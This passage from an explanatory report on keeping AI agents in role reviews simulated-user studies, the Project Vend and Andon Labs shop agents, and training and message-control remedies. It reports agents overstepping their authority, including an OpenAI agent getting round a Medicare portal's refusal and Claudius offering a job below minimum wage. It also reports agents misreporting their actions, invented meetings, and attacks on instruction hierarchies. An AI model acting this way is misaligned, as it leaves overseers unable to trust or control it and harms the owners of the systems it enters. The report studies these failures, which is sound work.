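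A prompt can also make a model more like a human customer in one way and less like one in another. Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings, telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. Over 50 tasks, the share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the overall likeness index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a small trial of one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might still work.

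In *MIRRORBENCH*, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured only how human the simulated user's messages were, not whether the task succeeded. They took 795 real conversations from four public collections and had a model summarise what each user wanted and how they behaved. A simulator then played that user, while the assistant's side stayed close to the original conversation so that the simulator faced much the same situation as the real user. Three statistics compared the variety of the simulator's words with that of real users, and three LLM-judge measures assessed how natural its messages seemed.

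Simulators that the judges rated as realistic sometimes had a range of vocabulary unlike that of real people, especially in conversations that required clarification. A simulated customer that sounds realistic in each conversation may therefore be a poor substitute for several hundred people who phrase their complaints differently. The choice of judge also affected the scores and sometimes the order of closely matched simulators.

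### Models trained to play users

A model trained as an assistant has to act against that training when it is prompted to play the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, specifically to play the user. They started with about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and used GPT-4o to summarise in general terms what each person wanted. UserLM-8b learned to produce the person's next message from this summary and the conversation so far. It also learned to produce a marker that ends the conversation after the assistant's last reply.

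Naous and colleagues began with a base model, which had no training as an assistant. In their tests, this worked better than retraining an assistant, which suggests that assistant training gets in the way of playing a user. They compared the result with assistants that had detailed prompts to write briefly, reveal things gradually and make occasional typos:

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | UserLM-8b | Real users |
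|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the user's role | 38.9% | 80.2% | 94.0% | |
| Sticks to the original request | 71.0% | 88.7% | 94.7% | |
| Ends the conversation when the person did (F1, out of 100) | 1.4 | 15.3 | 63.5 | |
| AI detector's average confidence that a human wrote the text | 3.3% | 0.0% | 80.2% | 90.2% |

To test whether a model stays in the role of the user, the researchers had the user ask a multiple-choice question. The assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. If the model playing the user then answered the question, it had gone back to acting as the assistant. GPT-4o did this in about 60% of cases. To test whether the model sticks to its request, they had the assistant suggest a different topic, which a user with a purpose should decline.

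GPT-4o did worse than its smaller version on most measures, and Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants make worse simulated users. The later comparison with 451 people only partly supports this. Among GPT models, those with greater general ability tended to behave more like people, but in other families general ability didn't reliably predict how human the behaviour was.

The choice of simulated user changed the result of a test. With GPT-4o as the assistant on mathematics and programming tasks, the success rate was 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but they didn't have people do the same tasks, so they can't show that it is closer to the success rate with human users.

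Some of the drop may come from UserLM-8b departing from the task. By the measure used, it introduced demands that weren't in the original task 43.8% of the time, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. For instance, it might forbid the assistant to use Python's built-in min and max functions. It also revealed less of the information the assistant needed, about 76% compared with 85%. Real users do both, but a tester needs to know whether an agent failed at the intended task or at one the simulated user made up.

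This weakness was more serious in customer service. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the index of Zhou, Sun and colleagues, below most of the general-purpose models they list. It included almost twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers per turn as people did, and sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. The agent succeeded less often with all four purpose-trained models than with human customers. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. UserLM-8b had learned from general summaries of what people wanted from ChatGPT, which are very different from a page of instructions about an airline booking.

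Newer models trained to play the customer may do better. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that its 9-billion-parameter model scored 94.0 on a test of behaviour over whole conversations, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5, but led by only 65.7 to 64.9 on a broader index of simulation ability. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) scores its trained customer separately on realism, on keeping to its role and on how well it exposes an agent's weaknesses. Separate scores let a builder see whether a new model has improved in one area but got worse in another.

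### Planting faults in the simulated customer

A high score for a simulator is useful only if a bad simulator would have scored lower. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested this by deliberately adding faults to a simulator. They used records of people working with agents on things like web apps and games, and had a model replay each person's part with a new agent. They then repeated the replay with one of ten faults added, such as pursuing a different goal, stopping too early, accepting broken work or favouring one agent over another.

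A fault counted as detected if at least one measure in a set fell reliably. Three existing sets each detected five or six of the ten faults. None detected a user who favoured one agent, although the favouritism changed the agents' scores and ranks. The combined scores rated users who accepted broken work above users with no fault, perhaps because an agreeable user contradicts its instructions less visibly.

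Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own set of measures detected all ten faults, but they designed both the faults and the measures, and a set with many measures has more chances to detect something. However, its measures of group behaviour could not pick out the damaged groups when only 10% to 50% of the conversations contained a user who accepted broken work. Another fault, stopping early, even made the simulated users look more human on some measures, because simulated users without that fault talked for longer than real people do.

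They then used their set to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions. No simulator was best at all three things they measured: ranking the agents correctly, matching the behaviour of users as a group, and staying true to the individual user. The simulator that ranked agents best did not behave most like people.

The shop can check its fidelity scores by planting faults in its simulated customer. In a random half of the test conversations, it could add a line telling the customer to accept whatever the front-desk agent offers, then compare the customer's scores in the two halves. If the scores are the same, they would fail to reveal a customer that had become too agreeable without being told to.

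## What has happened when models were given real jobs?

Since 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, have had models run shops with real money. Their accounts are case reports, not experiments, because each covers only one or a few agents and the operators changed the set-up as they went. But these agents worked for weeks or months, and many of their customers were trying to exploit them.

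### The shopkeeper

In the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment, and Anthropic's staff called the shopkeeper Claudius. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the role prompt. According to the prompt, the model owns a vending machine, its task is to make a profit by stocking popular products, and it goes bankrupt if its balance falls below zero. The prompt also gives the model a name, an email address and a "home office", and describes it as a digital agent that can pay people at Andon Labs by the hour for physical work.

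Claudius could search the web, email wholesalers, chat with customers on Slack (a workplace messaging service) and change prices. It also had tools for keeping notes, because the full history of the shop wouldn't fit in its context window. Its emails to wholesalers actually went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without the model knowing.

The shop lost money. The steepest drop came when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes, which had become a joke among the staff, and priced them below cost without checking what it had paid. It also handed out discount codes to people who asked and gave away items, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but offered them again within days.

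Anthropic blames many of the mistakes on missing tools and loose prompts, and suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too quick to grant requests. That suspicion fits the discounts well but some of the other mistakes badly. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. A shopkeeper too eager to please would have ordered the drink. For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It refused some requests too, including orders for sensitive items and attempts to get instructions for making harmful substances.

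### The blue blazer

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs about restocking, but no one named Sarah worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

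Staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry parcels, and Claudius sent several emails to Anthropic's security team. Claudius then wrote in its notes about a meeting, which never took place, where security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. It gave staff this explanation and resumed its normal work.

Claudius kept doing its job throughout, still trying to restock the shop and deliver orders, but it lost its character even though the role prompt stated that it was a digital agent. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or why it ended, but notes that the set-up was partly deceptive. For example, the model was talking to people on Slack when its instructions described email. Other details in the prompt may have contributed, because a shop owner with a name and a home office is usually a person and, according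 to Marks and colleagues, a model fills in a character from such evidence. But those details were there all month, so they can't explain why the episode happened on that day.

### A manager with the same weaknesses

The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and added a second machine in San Francisco and shops in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes how the shopkeeper, Claudius, also got a manager, another model instance named Seymour Cash. The manager set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it in a separate Slack channel. In one message, the manager required its approval for all financial decisions and prohibited prices below a 50% margin. It also made a subtraction error in that message, which made the shop appear about $64 closer to its revenue target than it was.

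| | Change after the manager arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down by about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

The manager reduced the kinds of generosity that Anthropic had worried about but allowed more of two others, including refunds, which cost the shop more than discounts. It rejected over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concludes that the business may have started making money in spite of the manager, and notes that the manager and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots.

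A supervisor that shares a model with the agents it oversees can be too strict or too lenient. The Reviewer in Yang and colleagues' mathematics teams, whose prompt told it to criticise, was too strict, whereas the shop's manager spent much of its time encouraging the shopkeeper. Some nights the manager and shopkeeper stopped discussing business and exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence", much like the copies of Claude Opus 4 that drifted into thanking each other. More forceful prompts eventually stopped this.

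### Checklists and narrower jobs

A required procedure helped more than the manager did. In the first phase, Claudius answered a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its prompt required it to check both with its research tools before replying. Its prices and delivery times increased, but both were more realistic. Better tools also helped, because the inventory system now always showed what the shop had paid for each item, and payment links let Claudius collect the money before placing an order.

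Anthropic also added Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered custom goods such as T-shirts and stress balls. Many of these made a decent profit. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division between the two agents' jobs, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Selling custom goods may also have helped, because customers can't compare their prices with those in a nearby shop.

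Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared during the second phase. It is hard to tell why, because the model, tools and prompts all changed over the same months, and the staff were also getting tired of haggling. Anthropic's view that the procedures were among the most effective changes is an operator's judgement that nobody tested by running the shop with and without them.

New customers soon found the shopkeeper's remaining weaknesses. Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test it in their newsroom, and the reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. In Anthropic's office, an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance. The manager, a second agent, had the same gaps in its knowledge as the shopkeeper, and both were ready to go ahead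 until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

### A shop and a café in 2026

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that sells books, candles and snacks. Its manager is Luna, an agent that was running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as of August. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and that Andon Labs rents the premises for $7,500 a month. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff.

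etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that a little over $60,000 of the budget was left after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and running the model had cost about the same. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25. The loss is weak evidence about how well the model can run a shop, because five months' rent alone comes to $37,500, and a person might also have struggled to cover that in a new shop.

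Luna's treatment of its staff is more informative. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Headlines about an AI firing someone leave out the company's role. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

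Accounts differ on how lenient Luna was. Stan describes months of warnings and extra training, while etailment mentions 27 late arrivals without a warning. A role prompt is in the model's input for every reply, but a rule that the agent writes for itself has an effect only if something brings it back into the input. The same would be true of any policy that the refund desk let its reviewer write.

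The staff didn't bear the full risk of these lapses, because Andon Labs employs them directly and guarantees their pay. According to etailment, the company has also had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law unless the workers themselves made sure it did.

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Mona kept to its role by ordering supplies and solving problems, as a café manager should, but it did so badly. A perfect score for role fidelity would not have ruled out these mistakes.

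### Keeping the task but exceeding the authority

During the second phase of Project Vend, an employee told Claudius that people were taking things from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked the employee to become its security officer and began to negotiate a wage of $10 an hour, well below California's minimum. Another member of staff had to point out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius was still acting as shopkeeper, but it had gone beyond what that role allowed.

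| Case | Did the agent keep its role? | Did it stay within its authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius gives away stock | Partly, as it served customers but neglected profit | Yes, since it set the prices |
| Claudius claims to be a person | It kept the job but lost the character | Yes |
| Claudius offers someone a job | Yes | No |
| An OpenAI agent opens non-public files | Yes | No |

In the last case, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, on 18 June 2026. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the portal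 refused the model's request for information, but the model got round the refusal and opened files that were not public. It also visited three other government websites, where officials said it had used only public information.

Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the portal held aggregate statistics, not individual patients' records. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that its models had taken actions it did not intend while trying to look up answers. The Australian government said OpenAI knew of the access in August but did not report it until 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened, when it wrote to a general inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and criticised the delay.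 He said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

OpenAI found a related problem in internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026 for ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, and it shelved the release in September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also misreported its own actions more often than its predecessor did.

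Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent that has learned to finish the job can treat a refused request as an obstacle to get around, just as it would a broken link.

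### Why the remedies differ

Remedies for role loss give the role more influence over what the model does. Claudius did better when a procedure made it take the steps a careful shopkeeper takes before quoting a price, and a clearer prompt or a well-placed reminder is meant to work the same way. But these remedies could also make an agent more likely to exceed its authority. If the Medicare agent's prompt had put more weight on finding the figures, the agent would have had more reason to keep trying after the portal blocked it. The agent needed limits that hold regardless of what the model writes, and an instruction to stop and report when it can't finish the task within them. At the refund desk, for instance, a front-desk agent that can't open an order should pass the case to a person instead of looking for another way in.

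Limiting an agent's authority does little good once the agent has stopped keeping to its role. In the second phase, Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so it had to ask a person before buying anything. This prevented reckless purchases but not reckless discounts, because setting prices was part of its job. Claudius also needed the manager's approval for financial decisions, but this limit failed because the manager was nearly as generous as Claudius.

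An agent that oversteps may also give a false account of it, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in some tests. Claudius's notes, which included an imaginary meeting, are a milder example. The operator therefore needs records that the agent doesn't write, and someone has to act on them quickly. In a separate incident on 20 September, a different OpenAI model reached a public chatbot from a training run that was supposed to be offline. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

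Some acts are failures of both kinds and need both remedies. An example is a front-desk agent promising a refund to a customer who keeps asking.

### What one incident can show about rates

Claudius's claim about wearing a blue blazer is enough to show that calling a model a "digital agent" in its role prompt doesn't guarantee that it will never claim to be human. But one incident is weak evidence of how often this happens. If such episodes occur at random, one episode in a month gives a 95% confidence interval for the rate of 0.025 to 5.6 a month, or from one every 40 months to more than one a week. Even that range applies only to Claude Sonnet 3.7, with that prompt and with customers who enjoyed confusing it. Anthropic describes no second episode in the later phase, but by then it had changed the model and the tools.

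Even this rough estimate isn't possible for the Medicare incident, because the number of chances for a breach is unknown. One breach would be a rate of 1% if OpenAI's agents met 100 refusals of that kind during training, but one in a million if they met a million. There may also have been more than one breach. OpenAI learned of this one about two months late, the Australian systems missed it, and Rai reports that the company expects it may find more incidents as it reviews what its models did.

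Repeated tests supply the number of trials needed to calculate how often a model misbehaves. The UK AI Security Institute ran simulations in which agents could attack software suppliers without permission, and Mint reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had already released, did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also rests on a comparison, since the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The press reports don't name those evaluations or give the scores, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the model did.

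## What keeps a model in its role?

A company that uses a model through an API can repeat the role prompt, check each message before it is sent, and limit the actions that the model's output can trigger. A company that can train the model has more options. Limiting the actions is the most dependable of these measures, but it reduces the consequences of a model leaving its role rather than preventing it.

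### Reminders

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* compares when to remind a model of its role and what to tell it. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, with either strong or moderate symptoms. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, all four models rated the latest lines on an 18-item ADHD questionnaire without seeing the role prompt. The total ranges from 0 to 54, and a falling score means the student shows fewer symptoms.

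The researchers ran 200 conversations under each of six conditions. Some students got a two-sentence reminder to stay in character, and others got their whole role prompt again. The prompts came either at three fixed points or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. In another condition, a separate model compared each symptom's latest rating with its first and wrote an instruction about the symptoms that had changed.

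| What the student received | When | First score | Last score | Later decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder | Fixed points | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole role prompt | Fixed points | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole role prompt | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction on the changed symptoms | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

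The percentages cover only the period after the second rating, because no reminder came before it. Over the whole conversation, the students with specific instructions lost 7.7 points, 61% less than the 19.9 lost by those with no help.

Waiting for drift before reminding the model gave no overall advantage over reminding it on a fixed schedule. It also took more reminders, with the typical student receiving four or five, compared with three on the fixed schedule. A shop can therefore skip the monitoring and repeat the whole role prompt every few turns, which requires only some extra tokens. Short reminders are a poorer choice for subtle roles, because they made no statistically significant difference to students with moderate symptoms.

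The effects may be small partly because the program deleted each reminder after the next reply. On the fixed schedule, the score hardly changed between two ratings when a reminder came between them, and fell by about five points when none did. That comparison exaggerates the difference because the periods without a reminder include the steep early fall. Still, the identity reminder in the coding sessions stayed in the history and worked for at least 20 more exchanges, so reminders that remain are worth testing.

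The 87% is less impressive than it seems because the model that wrote the instructions was given the ratings for all 18 symptoms, and the same ratings were then used to measure success. A student who mentions being distracted whenever told to would score well even if no listener found it convincing, and no people rated the conversations. The target was also the student's own first rating, so the instructions would help a student who started badly to continue that way. Each rating covered only two of the student's messages, and some of the decline may have occurred because the friend's later questions gave the student fewer chances to show symptoms.

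The result suggests correcting the simulated customer by naming the behaviour that no longer fits the role. If she has begun to accept every offer, telling her "you don't want store credit, and you haven't agreed to it" will probably help more than telling her to remember her role.

### Checking each message

A reminder changes what the model reads, but it doesn't stop a bad reply from reaching the other agents. *ATC* (short for Agent Trajectory Control; Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) describes a program that sits between the agents in a team and rewrites each message before the others see it.

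For each agent, the program needs a role contract and a list of the speech acts the role allows, such as asserting, questioning or delegating. A small model called an encoder turns each message into a list of numbers, *z*, a point in a space with many dimensions. The builder describes each role with 16 directions in that space, derived from the role description and examples of good conduct.

The program then measures four kinds of drift:

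| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| *D*<sub>out</sub> | How much of the message lies outside the agent's own role directions |
| *D*<sub>leak</sub> | How much of it lies along the directions of other agents' roles |
| *D*<sub>ling</sub> | How confident a classifier is that the message performs speech acts the role doesn't allow |
| *D*<sub>logic</sub> | How many prohibited behaviours it contains, plus how many required ones it lacks |

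Their weighted sum is the role-drift energy:

$$E = D_{\text{out}} + D_{\text{leak}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{ling}} + 0.75\,D_{\text{logic}}$$

In a pilot sample, messages that fitted the role averaged 0.36 and messages that didn't averaged 1.47.

Next, the program looks for a better position for the message:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\min_{z' \in S}\left[\lVert z' - z\rVert^2 + 0.5\,\lVert Qz'\rVert^2\right]$$

*S* is the set of points that the agent's own role directions can reach, and *Qz′* is the part of a candidate point that lies along other roles. The formula picks a point close to the original message, with a penalty for resembling other roles. The penalty is mild because some activities, such as asking for clarification, properly belong to more than one role. A model then rewrites the message to fit the contract and the target, and the program scores the new version.

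Maliha and colleagues say little about how a list of numbers guides a model that can only be prompted. Their published algorithm also releases the rewritten message whatever its new score. A builder who wants the score to control which messages are released has to add a limit and decide what happens to messages that exceed it.

### A verifier that starts to plan

Suppose a verifier, whose job is to check a plan, writes, "Send the contract to the retriever, then have the executor update the record." For simplicity, suppose also that the space has only two perpendicular directions, checking and planning, and that this message's coordinates are 0.6 on checking and 0.8 on planning.

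The part outside the verifier's role is 0.8, so *D*<sub>out</sub> is 0.8 squared, or 0.64. All of that part lies along the planner's direction, so *D*<sub>leak</sub> is also 0.64. The classifier gives a 90% probability that the message delegates work, which a verifier may not do, so *D*<sub>ling</sub> is 0.9. The message breaks a rule against giving other agents steps and doesn't name anything it is checking, so *D*<sub>logic</sub> is 2. The energy is 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.45 + 1.5, or 3.23.

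The closest point within the verifier's role scores 0.6 on checking and 0 on planning. In a similar case from the paper, the rewritten message says the verifier will check whether the retrieval step fits the task and whether the executor has enough evidence. If the new message scores 0.9 on checking and 0.1 on planning, with no forbidden speech acts or broken rules, its energy is 0.02.

The rewritten message keeps the verifier from directing the team, but it contains only a promise to check the plan. The verifier still has to check it on a later turn.

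### Do the tasks go better?

Maliha and colleagues tested the method on teams of ten and twelve agents. These are the results for twelve agents from at least five model families on EntCollabBench, a set of company workflows with permissions and approvals:

| Team | Messages that fit the role | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Role prompts only | 67.4% | 59.2% |
| Fixed workflow, the best alternative | 78.2% | 66.8% |
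| ATC | 93.5% | 76.4% |

The energy also fell, from 0.29 with the fixed workflow to 0.11, but this is weak evidence because the program rewrites messages to lower it. The share of messages that fit the role is more informative because a separate automated judge measures it. However, the judge may too easily accept messages that contain phrases like "I will check whether".

The task gains are harder to dismiss, and they seem to conflict with the results from Yang and colleagues' mathematics teams, where enforcing roles through fixed formats did not reliably improve accuracy. The difference in tasks may explain part of this. In a workflow with approvals, an agent can fail the task by overstepping its role, whereas a mathematics answer is right whichever agent finds it. But ATC also resolved more of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, 44.2% compared with 36.4% for the fixed workflow. That benchmark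 uses tests to grade the finished software fix, so the agents' roles don't affect the grading.

The gain may also come from ATC giving every message a second draft. The study didn't test a model that revises each message without any information about roles, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the roles. The source of the gain is also uncertain because the team still completed 69.7% of tasks with the rewriting step removed, over ten points more than with role prompts alone, and the paper doesn't explain what else would have changed the messages.

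The reported call and token counts are also puzzling. Compared with the fixed workflow, ATC rewrote every message but used only about 5% more tokens and 15.2 model calls per task instead of 13.6. Writing everything twice should take a good deal more of both. The team with role prompts alone made 12.4 calls per task, or about one per agent, so these tasks are a poor test of drift over long conversations.

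One version saved computation by rewriting only messages with an energy above 0.5, about a quarter of the total. It kept just under half of the gain over the fixed workflow on both measures. Rewriting less also reduces the risk of damaging good messages. In an audit of messages where roles legitimately overlapped, the full method did harm in 5.6% of cases, and in 18.4% when the penalty for resembling other roles was four times as strong. The refund desk could go further and check only for the most important messages, such as a front-desk agent promising a refund before the reviewer has approved it.

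### Training a steadier character

Training changes the model's weights, so it can keep a role without extra text in every conversation. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to play a patient in therapy, a student with a particular learning style and a partner in casual conversation. Simulated patients often stopped acting depressed after a few kind words, a failure similar to a simulated customer dropping her complaint.

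In their method, the model talks to another model, and an LLM judge marks whether each of its lines is consistent with the role prompt. Training then reinforces the lines marked consistent. Consistency rose in relative terms by 58.5% in casual conversation, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. The untrained model scored about 0.62, 0.82 and 0.66 out of 1 in the researchers' earlier measurements, so the trained model would score roughly 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90.

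The main score is the measure that training rewarded. Human readers confirmed the improvement, but they judged only ten of the trained model's conversations. Abdulhai and colleagues warn that the reward may also penalize a justified change of mind. A simulated patient who never improves is as unrealistic as one who recovers at once, and a simulated customer who stays angry after a refund would be an odd test case.

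In *OSPD*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to play fictional characters by having one copy of it teach another. The student copy gets a character summary of about 100 tokens and writes a reply. The teacher copy gets a full profile of about 2,000 tokens and computes how likely it would have been to write each token of that reply. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student learns to match the teacher closely where the teacher is nearly certain, as with a catchphrase, and keeps more variety elsewhere. Because the student learns from its own conversations, which run up to 40 turns, it also practises recovering from its own slips.

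| Training method | Consistency at 10 turns | Consistency at 60 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example dialogues | 82.0 | 60.0 |
| Reinforcement learning for consistency | 86.0 | 74.0 |
| Self-teaching | 88.2 | 83.0 |

The training method therefore matters more as the conversation gets longer. But the model is again a small one, Qwen2.5-7B, and the characters come from novels. *CustomerSim (2026)*, a paper on simulated shoppers, notes that most reinforcement learning for personas has dealt with game and fictional characters, not people with a task to complete.

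Larger developers also train for role-play. *The MiniMax-M2 Series (2026)* describes a separate role-play training track, with feedback from users of the company's products and a benchmark that deducts points when a model breaks character. MiniMax reports that the benchmark scores correlate strongly with user engagement. That correlation makes the benchmark useful for a companion app, but not necessarily for a front-desk agent.

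### Training a model to rank instructions

A front-desk agent can also lose its role because a customer tells it to do something else. OpenAI ranks message roles to prevent this, and a model can learn to follow that ranking more reliably. The model should follow each instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. If the developer asks for replies in French and the user asks for one sentence, the model should write one sentence in French. If the user asks for English, the model should ignore that request.

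In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 mini on conflicts between instructions of different rank. Each exercise has a high-ranking instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program that checks whether the reply obeys it. An attacking model writes a lower-ranking message, tries it on the model in training and revises it based on the result. The high-ranking instructions are easy to follow, so a failure nearly always means that the model obeyed the lower-ranking message instead.

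| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| System against developer | 86% | 86% |
| Success rate of human attackers | 36.2% | 11.7% |

The human attackers were 127 people who could refine their attempts and earned a bounty if they succeeded. The test in which developer and user conflict is the closest to the refund desk, where the shop is the developer and the customer is the user. The training made the model slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Its replies beat those of an older OpenAI model in 66% of comparisons, down from 71% before the training, and its style score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

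Training a model to resist can also teach it to refuse too much. To prevent this, some of the exercises included requests that only looked forbidden, such as one for a password that the instructions described as not confidential. Without these exercises, the model was slightly more robust, at 95.7%, but its helpfulness score on safety tests was 61.3% instead of 77.3%. A front-desk agent trained without them might refuse to tell a customer her own order number.

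The ranking settles only conflicts between instructions. A customer who describes her ruined birthday party gives no instruction, but her story may still lead the agent to make a promise. Models also sometimes fail to follow the ranking when instructions conflict directly. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time (2026)* reports that a model can give a user's request more internal weight than the system instruction it contradicts.

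A team of agents may also need more ranks than the usual labels provide, since a reviewer's message should probably outrank the shipping database but not the shop's policy. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents (2026)* introduces a benchmark with up to 12 ranks. Its coding tasks include contradictory instructions about naming and spacing, each given with its rank. None is disguised as an attack. According to *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents (2026)*, which summarises the results, the problem remains unsolved.

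### What role-play training can weaken

Training a model to stay in character can make it easier to misuse. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 copies of Llama 3 8B, each to play one character. Before this training, the model refused 98.5% of the harmful requests in a standard set. Afterwards, the copies refused an average of 74.8%, and copies playing more villainous characters tended to refuse less often. In one example, a model playing the hero of *Kung Fu Panda* used his playful tone to justify a harmful action.

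Training on harmless material can also weaken refusals, so some of this loss may come from retraining in general. The link between the loss and the characters' villainy suggests that the characters contribute too.

Zhao and colleagues reversed much of the drop in refusals caused by role-play training. They identified training examples that a deliberately unsafe version of the model favoured more than an in-character version did, and kept the model's output on those examples close to what it had been before training. For ten characters, the refusal rate averaged over three sets of harmful requests was 95.1% before training, 73.0% after ordinary role-play training and 87.1% with this correction. The model's role-play score didn't fall, although that score only measures how many words its answers share with reference answers.

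A simulated fraudster may need some of this willingness to misbehave, but the front-desk agent doesn't. If the shop trains a model to play difficult customers, it should keep that model away from real customers. A company could use activation capping for the front-desk agent instead.

### Limits outside the model

These methods all make a lapse less likely, but none rules it out. Because the model will still sometimes leave its role, another kind of control limits what can happen when it does. The front-desk agent's lack of a payment tool is one such limit. Maliha and colleagues trace this idea to older software practice, including role-based access control, a 1990s scheme that attaches permissions to jobs instead of individuals.

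A typed output must fit a fixed form. The front-desk agent might have to submit an order number, an amount and a reason from a list of six. The program rejects anything else, so a written apology can't trigger a payment. It can also compare the amount with the price the customer paid. But it can't check whether the kettle is broken, and a wrong request in the right format passes. Strict forms also stop some legitimate work, as in the enforced mathematics teams, where up to 17% of runs ended without a result.

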